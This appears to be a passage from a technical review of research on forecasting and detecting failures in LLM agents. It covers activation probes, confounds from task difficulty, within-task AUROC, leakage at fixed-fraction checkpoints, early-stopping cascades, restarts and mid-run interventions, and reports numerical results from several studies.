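An agent that settles too early on a wrong interpretation may show no sign of doubt. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B. They gave the agent 100 questions from HotpotQA, many of which require facts from several documents, and ran it ten times on each. At a given step, they measured how similar the activations were across the $n$ runs of a question:

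$$\text{Sim}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(h_i,h_j).$$

When similarity at step 4 was greater, the runs varied less in how many steps they took (correlation −0.35). Two other models showed the same pattern. A classifier given activations from three unfinished runs per question predicted whether the agent's behaviour would be stable or variable with an average AUROC of 0.81.

Stability predicts failure poorly, though. Average similarity was 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Probes trained to predict whether a single run would be correct had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56. They had little to learn from, because 87 of the 100 questions had the same outcome in all ten runs. That left roughly 100 distinct examples for activation vectors with 8,192 entries.

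Some of the questions grouped as consistently wrong may also have been answered correctly in different words. At least 23% of answers seem to have counted as wrong in this analysis, but only about 8% did when Mehta and Datta used a more lenient comparison for the same agent and questions.

Retrieved text explains most of the link between activations and stability, because runs that retrieve similar documents contain similar text and therefore have similar activations. Overlap in retrieved text correlated more strongly with variation in run length (−0.63) than the activations did, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text, the activations added no reliable information about stability. The link was also absent on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful.

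They then told the agent, after its third step, to commit to a strategy. This instruction reduced variation in run length by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length, but did not significantly change accuracy (90.8% against 90.2%).

### Anomalies without failure labels

Apart from the similarity measure, the probes described so far learn from labelled examples, whereas anomaly scores need only successful runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* tests an anomaly score on silent failures, in which the agent misses its goal without an error message or a crash.

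Distance from normal activations could be used to detect these failures. It is harder to tell whether the distance rises when the run goes wrong. The researchers replayed failing runs from earlier points to look for a decisive step, but could verify such a step in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). The labelled steps were usually near the end of the run, so a baseline that always guesses a late step can appear to locate errors.

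*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) instead follows how the activations move from one turn to the next. It measures changes in their direction (curvature) and whether they are spreading out or settling down. Across four tasks and three models, these measures separated correct from incorrect runs before the runs ended. In failed runs, the activations tended to reverse direction and settle too early. These measures are more promising for forecasting than a measure of finished runs, but they need the same checks for elapsed time and task difficulty as the trained probes.

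Changes in activations can also accompany ordinary changes of mind. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) groups the activations of an agent's sentences without labels, then checks which groups appear when the agent commits to a decision. One group accounted for 14.0% of commitment sentences and 5.9% of other sentences at matching positions. The researchers interpret such groups as signs that the agent is revising its decision, whether or not it has made a mistake. An alarm based on them could therefore interrupt an agent that is correcting itself.

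### What a probe cannot show

A probe can find information in the activations that the agent doesn't use to make its choices. Testing whether that information has a causal role requires changing the activations and observing the agent's behaviour. Kaur and colleagues did this in ScienceWorld, a text environment with simple science experiments, by pushing the agent's activations at step 3 in the direction associated with success. Performance improved by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% for the simpler method of generating several attempts and keeping the best. This small gain is weak evidence that the direction affects success, and it leaves open whether the activations that predict failure also cause it. Tatsat and Shater removed individual features but measured only the effect on their probe's output, so their test does not show how the agent's behaviour would have changed.

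A probe meant to predict an agent's action may detect the situation instead. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, by Fomin, David and LeVi, tested whether probes could predict harmful behaviour before it occurred. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another gave no improvement in five of the six combinations. The study concerns misbehaviour rather than failed tasks, but a failure probe trained on a mix of hard and easy tasks could make the same error.

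Activations also can't predict every failure. Two runs with identical text so far have identical activations, apart from rounding, so no probe can tell which of them will later make a mistake because of random sampling. Other failures depend on facts the model lacks. If an agent has learned a false fact about a software library, its activations may look the same as they do when it is right. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used activations from the prompt alone to predict, for example, whether a model would decline to answer, but the same approach did not work for predicting whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be wrong.

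Most of the high scores come from models with eight billion parameters or fewer in text games, and may not hold for frontier agents that work on software for hours. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an agent can solve ALFWorld with a fixed search order and one observed fact per container, so a probe there may only need to detect how far the search has gone. The paper also found that several trained agents mostly ignored reports that an action had failed, so they may typically fail in different ways from agents that read an error message and try something else.

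There is less evidence from harder tasks. *Explore-Consolidate Dynamics in Cross-Probe Coherence Separate Successful and Failed LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) examined 99 attempts by Qwen3.6-27B at SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks. It measured how closely several probes rose and fell together during a run. Averaged over the whole run, this coherence separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.677, a modest result even for failure detection. Ashok and May found that probes worked better on larger models but worse on longer outputs. Frontier agents are larger than the models in most of these experiments and also write much more, so the two effects work against each other.

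## Comparisons of repeated runs of the same task

A monitor can score well just by recognising hard tasks. To rule this out, researchers can have the same agent attempt the same task many times and check whether its failed runs get higher risk scores than its successful ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made this comparison in four collections of recorded runs and found that the signals they tested barely separated failures from successes early in a run.

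### Two Django tasks

One example uses two bug-fixing tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs themselves and gives each one its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, so there are 100 pairs of a failed run and a successful run to compare. A tie counts as half a correct ranking.

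| Pair | Number of pairs | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy one | 81 | 81 |
| Failure and success on the same task | 18 | 9 |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard one | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.900. But all ten runs of a task have the same score, so the within-task AUROC is 0.500.

The same calculation works for any collection. Let $P_u$ and $N_u$ be the numbers of failed and successful runs in unit $u$, where a unit is one model paired with one task. The share of pairs that come from the same unit is

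$$w=\frac{\sum_u P_uN_u}{\bigl(\sum_u P_u\bigr)\bigl(\sum_u N_u\bigr)},$$

and the pooled AUROC is a weighted average,

$$A_{\text{pool}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ covers pairs from the same unit and $A_{\text{cross}}$ covers all other pairs. In the Django example, $w$ is 0.18 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82.

The weight $w$ shrinks as tasks are added, because each failure can then be paired with successes from more tasks. With 500 tasks that each had five failures and five successes, $w$ would be 0.2%. It is lower in real collections because agents solve some tasks on every run and others on none. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that more than 99.93% of pairs came from different tasks or models. At that weight, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1.0 would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004 if the other comparisons stayed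 the same.

Pooled AUROC measures more than task difficulty. A monitor that identified every failing run would rank those runs above all successful runs, including those on other tasks, so its pooled AUROC would be 1.0.

Within-task AUROC uses only tasks with at least one failure and one success, so it excludes tasks where every run had the same outcome. Among runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, only 22% of units had both outcomes. This share tends to rise with the number of attempts. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both outcomes is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten.

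### How far difficulty alone can go

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a "difficulty oracle" to find out how high a score task difficulty alone could produce. The oracle scores each run by the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three Llama-3 models and 0.974 on 67,074 runs of another coding agent, OpenHands.

Scoring each run by the failure rate of the task's other runs keeps its own outcome out of its score, but it distorts comparisons within a task. If four of ten runs fail, each failed run scores 3/9 and each successful run scores 4/9. Every failure then ranks below every success, so the within-task AUROC is zero. The researchers therefore used the task's overall failure rate for within-task comparisons, which gives every run the same score and an AUROC of 0.5.

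The oracle relies on a record of earlier attempts, which a new task does not have. Predictors that used only the issue text and the name of the software project had pooled AUROCs of 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on the OpenHands runs. Predictors based on the first two turns reached about 0.64 and 0.66, or slightly higher. The oracle therefore shows that difficulty could explain a high pooled score, but it does not show that any particular monitor works by detecting difficulty.

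The case is stronger on LiveClawBench, a benchmark covering ten subject areas. Seventeen models each attempted every task about three times. Predicting outcomes from the difficulty level and subject area assigned by the benchmark's creators gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826, higher than any predictor based on the runs themselves. Using the outcomes of the same model's other attempts at the task gave 0.894, and adding information from the whole current run raised this only to 0.923.

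### Keeping the model fixed as well

Comparing runs of the same task is not enough to show that a predictor has learned something about the run if different models produced the runs. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied seven models that each attempted the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified once. They trained predictors on the text of each run up to step 20. These predictors had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.61 between runs of the same task, but each of those runs came from a different model.

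Predicting failure for the model with the worse overall record scored 0.72. The text predictors ranked 68% to 69% of pairs correctly when the weaker model failed and the stronger one succeeded, but only 42% when the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded. A predictor that tracked how a run was going should do better than chance in both cases. These predictors had apparently learned to recognise the models from their text, although their input did not identify the models.

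Shi and Assunção also estimated each task's difficulty from the failure rate of 16 other models. This estimate had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.62 to 0.63 for the text predictors. After they accounted for difficulty and the model's overall ability, adding the full text up to step 20 changed the pooled AUROC by −0.001 (90% interval −0.003 to 0.000).

Shi and Assunção tested whether a model's outcomes vary between runs of the same task, since there would be little to predict if it almost always succeeded or almost always failed at each one. They used a separate collection, in which two Llama models attempted each of 522 tasks at least four times. Differences between runs by the same model on the same task accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, and task difficulty accounted for 53%. Failures that another attempt might have avoided are therefore common, but many may depend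 on chance events later in the run, which no early signal could predict.

### Early signals within a task

The table shows how well predictors based on observable behaviour, such as message lengths, error words and repeated actions, did on the SWE-agent runs. A turn is one message from the agent and the result it gets back.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
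| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

On the OpenHands runs, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. Before the agent had done anything, EarlyEval, a released monitor, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on these tasks but a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.500. Its within-task AUROC was still below 0.58 when the runs ended.

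A model's activations might contain information that its behaviour doesn't show. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used runs from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), a study of whether a coding agent's activations contain information about the program it will write. Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. The records include the exact tokens, so the researchers could recover the activations by replaying the runs.

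The researchers cut the runs after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns and took the activations at the last token from four layers. They then trained linear probes on data split by task. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for multiple tests, only one combination of layer and turn did significantly better than chance, a Qwen probe that scored 0.551.

A fault in the probing method is unlikely to explain these results. When the researchers added a feature that encoded the outcome, the probe detected it with an AUROC of 1.000. Probes of the real activations also identified the software project almost perfectly and predicted nearly all the variation in run length.

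On the Laguna runs, a baseline using only token and turn counts had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at all four cut-off points. Its within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, about chance. All runs compared at the same turn have the same turn count, so the baseline must have relied on the number of tokens. At turn 1, that number depends largely on the length of the task description, which is the same in every attempt at a task.

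### More signal in later turns and weaker models

Within-task AUROC can appear to rise over a run only because short runs drop out of the comparison. To rule this out, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed the same 63,657 SWE-agent runs, all at least ten turns long. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 at turn 1 to 0.598 at turn 10, so run-level information accumulates.

That is still too low to be useful for stopping runs. In a replay of the Laguna runs under fixed token budgets, early stopping began to help only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. Training a predictor specifically to rank runs of the same task raised its score only slightly, to 0.526 at turn 1 and 0.547 at turn 5.

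The signal was also weaker in stronger models. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the correlation between a model's capability and its within-task AUROC was −0.662. The weakest model's failures were fairly predictable, with an AUROC of 0.832, while the two strongest models had AUROCs of 0.444 and 0.490. On the SWE-agent runs, the AUROC at turn 10 was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

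The figures for individual LiveClawBench models are imprecise because each is based on only about 60 pairs on average. The models also differ in more than capability. If the pattern is real, this could be because weak agents make visible mistakes, such as malformed commands, while strong agents more often submit plausible but wrong fixes. Either way, results from small models may make failures look more predictable than they are in the strongest agents.

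### How checkpoints can leak the future

Many studies test a monitor after a fixed fraction of each run, such as 25%. This gives the monitor information about the run's total length, which would not be available in live use. Suppose successful runs take 20 turns and failed ones take 40. At the 25% mark, the record of a successful run contains five turns and that of a failed run contains ten, so counting the turns separates them perfectly. In live use, every run has a record of five turns at turn 5, so the count cannot separate them.

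Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured this leak by rebuilding Automata, a published monitor that represents a run as a path through a small set of states. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark but 0.566 at a fixed turn, when it had seen a similar amount of the run. Final run length alone had an AUROC of 0.614, so leaked length probably explains much of the difference.

Checking all runs at the same turn prevents this leak, as well as the elapsed-time shortcut found in robot experiments. Li and colleagues checked their search agents at fractions of each run's length, so their halfway scores may be too high, even though they were already weak. Because the agents attempted each question several times, the data would also allow comparing runs of the same question at fixed steps.

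### The same test on reasoning problems

Similar doubts apply to models that solve mathematical problems by writing out their reasoning, without tools. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) closely reconstructed a published result in which a probe predicted from the first four tokens whether the final answer would be right. The data contained 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, at each of 128 problems.

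The probe's pooled AUROC at the fourth token was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Bulut then compared attempts at the same problem, on the 22 problems that had enough failures and successes. The AUROC fell to 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and was also indistinguishable from chance at nine later points, up to token 512.

The pooled score also fell, to 0.586 at token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 onward. Bulut attributes this to early activations still containing information about the problem, which fades as the model writes. A difficulty signal should fade like this, whereas a signal about the attempt should grow as the model does more work.

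On a much larger dataset of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, difficulty alone matched published probes. The success rate of the other attempts at the same problem predicted whether a solution was correct with an AUROC of 0.873, even though most problems had only one other attempt.

A probe trained on many problems could miss a signal that differs from problem to problem, so Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. At the fourth token, the average AUROC of these probes was still no better than chance, but the probes for three problems scored between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of those problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model gave an answer with little reasoning. Some failures are therefore detectable almost immediately, but the three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. Another probe, trained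 after subtracting each problem's average activations, reached an AUROC of 0.556 at token 32.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, found a similar drop with four other models. They sampled 32 attempts per question and trained probes on activations from 15% of the way through each attempt. The average AUROCs on three benchmarks were 0.68, 0.66 and 0.72 across questions, but 0.55, 0.51 and 0.52 between attempts at the same question.

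Their second method did much better. It trains on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same question, matched by how far each attempt has progressed. Using activations from the last phase, it had within-question AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.94 on new questions. By then the model has almost reached its answer, so these scores are closer to a measure of failure detection than of forecasting. They still show that activations can contain information about a particular attempt, and that a probe may need same-question training pairs to find it.

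### Runs of the same task can look very different by the end

The strongest evidence that failed and successful runs of the same task can be told apart comes from the agents' visible actions. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) collected 50 runs per task from each of three models in customer service, tool use and simulated medical diagnosis, and kept only tasks with both successes and failures. A separate text model converted each action and each reply from the environment into a list of numbers, so the method works without access to the agent's activations.

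For each task, simple classifiers were trained on about 33 labelled runs and tested on the rest. With complete runs, the best classifier had an average AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark. Differences in difficulty between tasks cannot explain these scores, because each AUROC was calculated within a single task.

The result is consistent with the weak early scores, because the classifiers used the whole run and labelled examples from the same task. Suppose a customer-service agent sometimes refunds the wrong order. A classifier trained on several examples of that mistake on that task can easily recognise another, but a monitor trained on other tasks has no such examples.

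Gill and colleagues also trained a version that makes predictions during a run, but only when it is confident. At a 90% confidence threshold, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs early and predicted 84% of their outcomes correctly. In the tool-use tasks, it stopped 37% of runs and predicted 90% correctly. On medical diagnosis, its accuracy was near chance. These figures combine tasks with different success rates, so they don't measure how well it distinguishes successful from failed runs of the same task. For example, if an agent solves a task 80% of the time, a predictor can be right 80% of the time by always predicting success.

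This version still needs a few labelled runs of each new task. Collecting them is practical during training, when an agent attempts the same task many times, but not when a user asks for a bug fix that nobody has attempted before.

### What the hidden-state results leave open

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested hidden-state probes on only two open models, both doing coding tasks. They used four layers and, at each checkpoint, only the last token the agent had written. Signs of uncertainty might be clearer while the agent is reasoning about a confusing error message than at the end of its turn. The probes were linear, so they could not detect patterns that depend on interactions between activations. To save memory, the researchers excluded Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens, which reduced the usable tasks from 203 to 142.

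The experiment could also have missed a weak signal. The standard error of the within-task AUROC for Laguna was 0.0193. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors:

$$0.5+2.8\times 0.0193\approx 0.554 .$$

The results are good evidence against a strong linear signal at the positions tested, but early activations may still contain some information about the run. For example, a true within-task AUROC of 0.53 could easily have gone unnoticed.

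### The text-game probes remain ambiguous

These findings cast doubt on, but do not refute, the high first-round scores that Ruan and colleagues reported for probes predicting failure in text games. Their agents were small, and failures seem more predictable in weaker models. The games are also much shorter than coding tasks, so the first action in a game may reveal as much as several turns of a coding run.

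Splitting the data by task, as they did, does not control for difficulty, which can still vary within each task. Suppose half of the recipes in TextCraft are short and the agent fails 14% of its attempts at them, while the other half are long and it fails 86%. A probe that detected only recipe length would have a pooled AUROC of 0.86, the same as the best first-round score, even though it could not predict which of two attempts at the same recipe would fail.

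The rise over the first three rounds of the shopping game WebShop is also ambiguous. Every attempt at a given request may include a search that finds no suitable product. The probe would then be detecting that the request is hard, which only became apparent after the search.

The recorded runs could resolve this without any new experiments, because they include repeated attempts, eight per task in TextCraft and four in WebShop. For each round, one would take the existing probe scores, compare only failed and successful attempts by the same model at the same task, and average the results using the weights in the formula for $A_{\text{within}}$:

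$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_u P_uN_uA_u}{\sum_u P_uN_u},$$

where $A_u$ is the AUROC for unit $u$. A second probe, trained on pairs of attempts at the same task, would check whether the original training had missed a run-level signal.

There are probably enough runs to detect a strong signal. Suppose 40 of the TextCraft tasks had four failures and four successes each. If the scores contained no run-level information, chance alone would make the within-task AUROC vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

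$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_u P_uN_u(P_u+N_u+1)/12}}{\sum_u P_uN_u}=\frac{\sqrt{480}}{640}\approx 0.034 .$$

The analysis would then have a good chance of detecting a true value of 0.60 or higher. A first-round score of 0.75 within tasks would be strong evidence that the signal gives early warning about the run itself, while a score near 0.5 would suggest that the 0.86 came mostly from recognising hard recipes.

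## Experiments that act on the forecast

An alarm is useful only if the response to it leads to a better result. Researchers test this with replays and live experiments. In a replay, they apply an alarm rule to recorded runs and calculate what would have happened. This works for stopping a run, because the record shows what resources the rest of the run used and whether it succeeded. Restarts and warnings need a live experiment, in which the agent continues after the intervention, because the record doesn't show how the agent would have responded.

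### A cascade of gates

Ruan and colleagues used replay to estimate how many tokens their hidden-state probes could save by stopping runs early. A gate after each of the first six rounds stopped the run if the probe's risk score was above that round's threshold. Because false alarms can add up across gates, the researchers limited the loss of successful runs both at each gate and across all six.

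Each gate has a budget $t$, the minimum share of successful runs it must let through. To set its threshold, the researchers take the $n$ successful calibration runs that reached the gate and count the $k$ runs that score no higher than a candidate threshold. The observed share $k/n$ could be high by luck, so they use an exact binomial lower bound instead. This is the survival rate $p$ at which $k$ or more survivors would occur only 5% of the time:

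$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05 .$$

The threshold is the lowest score for which this bound is at least $t$. With 80 successful runs, a budget of 90% lets the gate stop up to three of them, and a budget of 95% lets it stop none. Eighty runs are too few to support a budget of 98%, so a gate with that budget never stops a run.

The researchers then use a search to choose all six budgets jointly. Each can be 85, 90, 95, 98, 99 or 100%, which gives $6^6=46{,}656$ combinations. They simulate every combination on a separate set of runs and choose the one that saves the most tokens while retaining a share of successes at least two percentage points above the target. If no combination qualifies, the cascade stops no runs.

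The table shows the average share of tokens saved across 20 random divisions of the tasks.

| Environment and model | Best single gate, 90% of successes kept | Cascade, 90% kept | Cascade, 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
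| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

The cascade's advantage over a single gate is largest on WebShop, where the signal takes longer to appear. The average share of successes retained stayed within 2.4 points of the target. On ALFWorld, with a 95% target, the cascade saved 10.7% of tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B but only 1–4% for Qwen3-1.7B, which had too few successful runs to set aggressive thresholds.

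### What a guarantee costs in data

The two-point margin is a precaution, not a guarantee, because the search picks the best of thousands of combinations on the same runs. To get a guarantee, Ruan and colleagues propose freezing the cascade and then testing it once on successful runs that the search did not use. The binomial bound from this test is valid however many combinations the search tried.

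Even a cascade that stops none of $n$ successful runs can't earn a certificate for 100%. If its true survival rate were $p$, all $n$ runs would survive with probability $p^n$, so the lower bound is the $p$ for which $p^n=0.05$. To certify a target $\rho$, one therefore needs

$$0.05^{1/n}\ge\rho ,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\rho}.$$

For a target of 98%, $n$ must be at least 148.3, so the test needs 149 successful runs. For 99%, it needs 299.

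Those numbers are enough only if the cascade stops none of the runs. With 114 successful runs and a target of 90%, the cascade can stop at most five of them and still pass the test. A cascade that really keeps 92% of successes would stop about nine on average and pass only about one time in ten. The savings in the table come from cascades chosen with the margin, so certifying them would require much more data or stricter thresholds that save less.

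The bound also assumes that runs are independent. TextCraft has eight attempts at each recipe, and these probably tend to pass or fail the gates together. If so, 149 successes on 20 recipes would provide less evidence than 149 successes on 149 different recipes.

### Spending the same tokens on easier tasks

An operator might gain more by choosing tasks well than by stopping runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared the two approaches by replaying recorded runs. Each policy had a fixed token budget and picked an unsolved task at every turn. The researchers then drew one of the agent's recorded runs of that task at random, subtracted the tokens it used from the budget, and noted whether it had succeeded. The score was the number of different tasks solved.

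The main policy for choosing tasks used Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration against known rewards. It keeps a probability distribution over each task's success rate, starting from another model's record on the same task. It draws a rate $q$ at random from each distribution, picks the task with the highest $q/c$, where $c$ is the task's average token use, and updates that task's distribution after each result.

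On the Qwen3.6-35B coding runs, this policy solved 162 tasks on average with two million tokens. A policy that took tasks in turn solved 53, and one given every task's true success rate solved 173.

The researchers tested aborting on 250 tasks from the Laguna runs, using a monitor based on the agent's visible actions up to turn 5. Aborting alone solved 17.2 to 49.0 fewer tasks than task choice, depending on the budget. It also solved no more tasks than taking them in turn. Adding the monitor to task choice reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

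They then simulated monitors of known quality to find out when aborting would help. Adding a monitor to task choice began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and 0.93 with five million. Real early monitors scored far lower, at 0.50 to 0.55. A smaller budget probably requires a better monitor because there are still plenty of easy tasks to choose, and most of those runs succeed anyway. On the OpenHands runs, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of two to ten million tokens, though it did with 25 million.

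### Tokens saved and tasks solved

Ruan and colleagues measured tokens saved on a fixed set of runs, whereas Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured tasks solved with a fixed number of tokens. If a policy saves a share $s$ of tokens and keeps a share $\rho$ of successes, the number of tokens per success changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1-s}{\rho}.$$

The best TextCraft result gives $0.398/0.90\approx 0.44$, so each success takes less than half as many tokens. This is useful to an operator with an endless supply of similar tasks. But some token savings require little skill. Cancelling a random tenth of all runs before they start saves 10% of tokens and keeps 90% of successes, which leaves the number of tokens per success unchanged.

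Task difficulty alone can do much better than that. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of runs on 50 easy tasks and 10% of runs on 50 hard ones, and every run uses the same number of tokens. One run of each task gives 45 successes on the easy tasks and five on the hard ones. Skipping the hard tasks would then save half the tokens and keep 90% of the successes, without using any information from the runs. A probe that detected hard tasks after one round would save almost as much.

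In the fixed-budget replay, choosing which tasks to run already achieves this saving. A monitor can add to it only by identifying bad runs of the chosen tasks, so within-task AUROC matters there. Within-task AUROC matters less to an operator who must run every task once and wants to limit the bill.

The two studies also used different signals. Aborting did no better than taking tasks in turn, which suggests that the coding monitor was not good at recognising hard tasks. Neither study compares Ruan and colleagues' probes with a policy that skips hard tasks.

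Choosing which tasks to attempt isn't always possible, since a user may need one particular bug fixed. It also requires a record of earlier attempts or a good estimate of difficulty, and the replay additionally gave the policies each task's true average cost.

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes monitoring in the cost per solved task, dividing the combined cost of the agent and the monitor by the number of tasks still solved with monitoring. The monitor consists of five small language models that read the agent's last three actions and results, so it uses visible text rather than internal signals. The table shows its results in a replay of coding runs from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

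| Benchmark and agent | Change in cost per solved task | Successes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100.0% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% |

The researchers set the thresholds to stop about 5% of successful runs, but on Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna the monitor stopped 28%. The cost per solved task fell there, but the number of tasks solved also fell sharply.

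Claude Opus 5 was the best forecaster in the study but one of the least cost-effective. When it judged the Verified runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, its AUROC was 0.747, compared with 0.561 for the small monitor. But its fees came to $127, which raised the cost per solved task by 35%. Hidden-state probes could do better on cost per solved task because they need no second model.

### Restarting a stopped run

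The tokens saved by stopping a run can be used for another attempt. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested both stopping and restarting on SWE-bench Verified. Their monitor is a small language model that reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps. It was trained partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, matched by progress. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps.

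They used replay to measure stopping and compared the monitor with a step counter and with AgentStop, an earlier method that combines token probabilities with token counts and signs of repetition. The table shows the share of tokens saved when the target was to stop no more than 5% of successful runs.

| Agent's model | Text monitor | AgentStop | Step counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
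| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemma4-31B | 14.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | not available | 12.0% |

Of the three, only AgentStop uses an internal signal, and at this setting it did little better than the step counter. It could not monitor Gemini 3 Flash because the model's interface does not provide token probabilities.

Wang and colleagues tested restarts by running new attempts live. Each new attempt starts without the old conversation, but the agent can inspect and apply the code changes from the stopped run. With a looser threshold, chosen to stop no more than 25% of runs that would have succeeded, these restarts raised the share of tasks solved by Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 71.8% and used 43.8% more tokens. Restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8% and used 18.2% more tokens.

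The difference follows from the reported rates. Out of 1,000 runs, about 666 would succeed and 334 would fail. The monitor would stop roughly 228 of the failures and 160 of the successes.

| Type of restart | Failures rescued | Successes lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing | 46 | 44 | 2 |
| With the old code changes on offer | 66 | 14 | 52 |

The biggest benefit of keeping the old changes is that fewer false alarms turn into failures. This depends partly on letting the agent continue after the alarm until it has made no edits for five steps. Of the stopped runs that would otherwise have succeeded, 8.8% failed with this delay and 18.8% failed when the researchers stopped them immediately. The comparison didn't include restarts of randomly chosen runs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on the monitor's choice of runs.

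### Interrupting a run in progress

A monitor can try to correct the agent during a run instead of stopping it. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this live with three agents. A small critic model read each step and estimated the risk of failure. When the estimate passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

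The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on steps from new tasks, but its interventions often lowered the agents' success rates. On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5% even with the least harmful of the four versions tested. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, it fell from 46.7% to 16.7%. GLM-4.7's success rate on HotpotQA was unchanged at best, and Qwen-3-8B's fell by at least 2.3 points. The only clear gain was on ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%.

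Suppose a share $p$ of runs would fail without intervention. If intervening rescues a share $r$ of those runs and ruins a share $d$ of the others, the success rate changes by

$$\Delta=p\,r-(1-p)\,d ,$$

which is positive only if $p>d/(r+d)$. In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, 89% of runs failed, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the rule correctly predicted a gain. An agent that fails half the time would get worse with the same $r$ and $d$.

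Vasudev and colleagues recommend a small trial like this before deploying any intervention. But if only about one run in nine succeeds, one attempt at each of 50 tasks yields about five successes, very few for estimating $d$. Some runs also change outcome between attempts without any intervention, so $r$ and $d$ both overstate the intervention's effects.

Better timing alone would not have solved the problem on HotpotQA. Qwen-3-8B succeeded in 57% of runs without intervention, 51% with the critic, 49% when the system intervened at random steps at the same rate, and 53% when the system intervened only after step 5. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, which led the agent to change course when it was about to give a correct answer.

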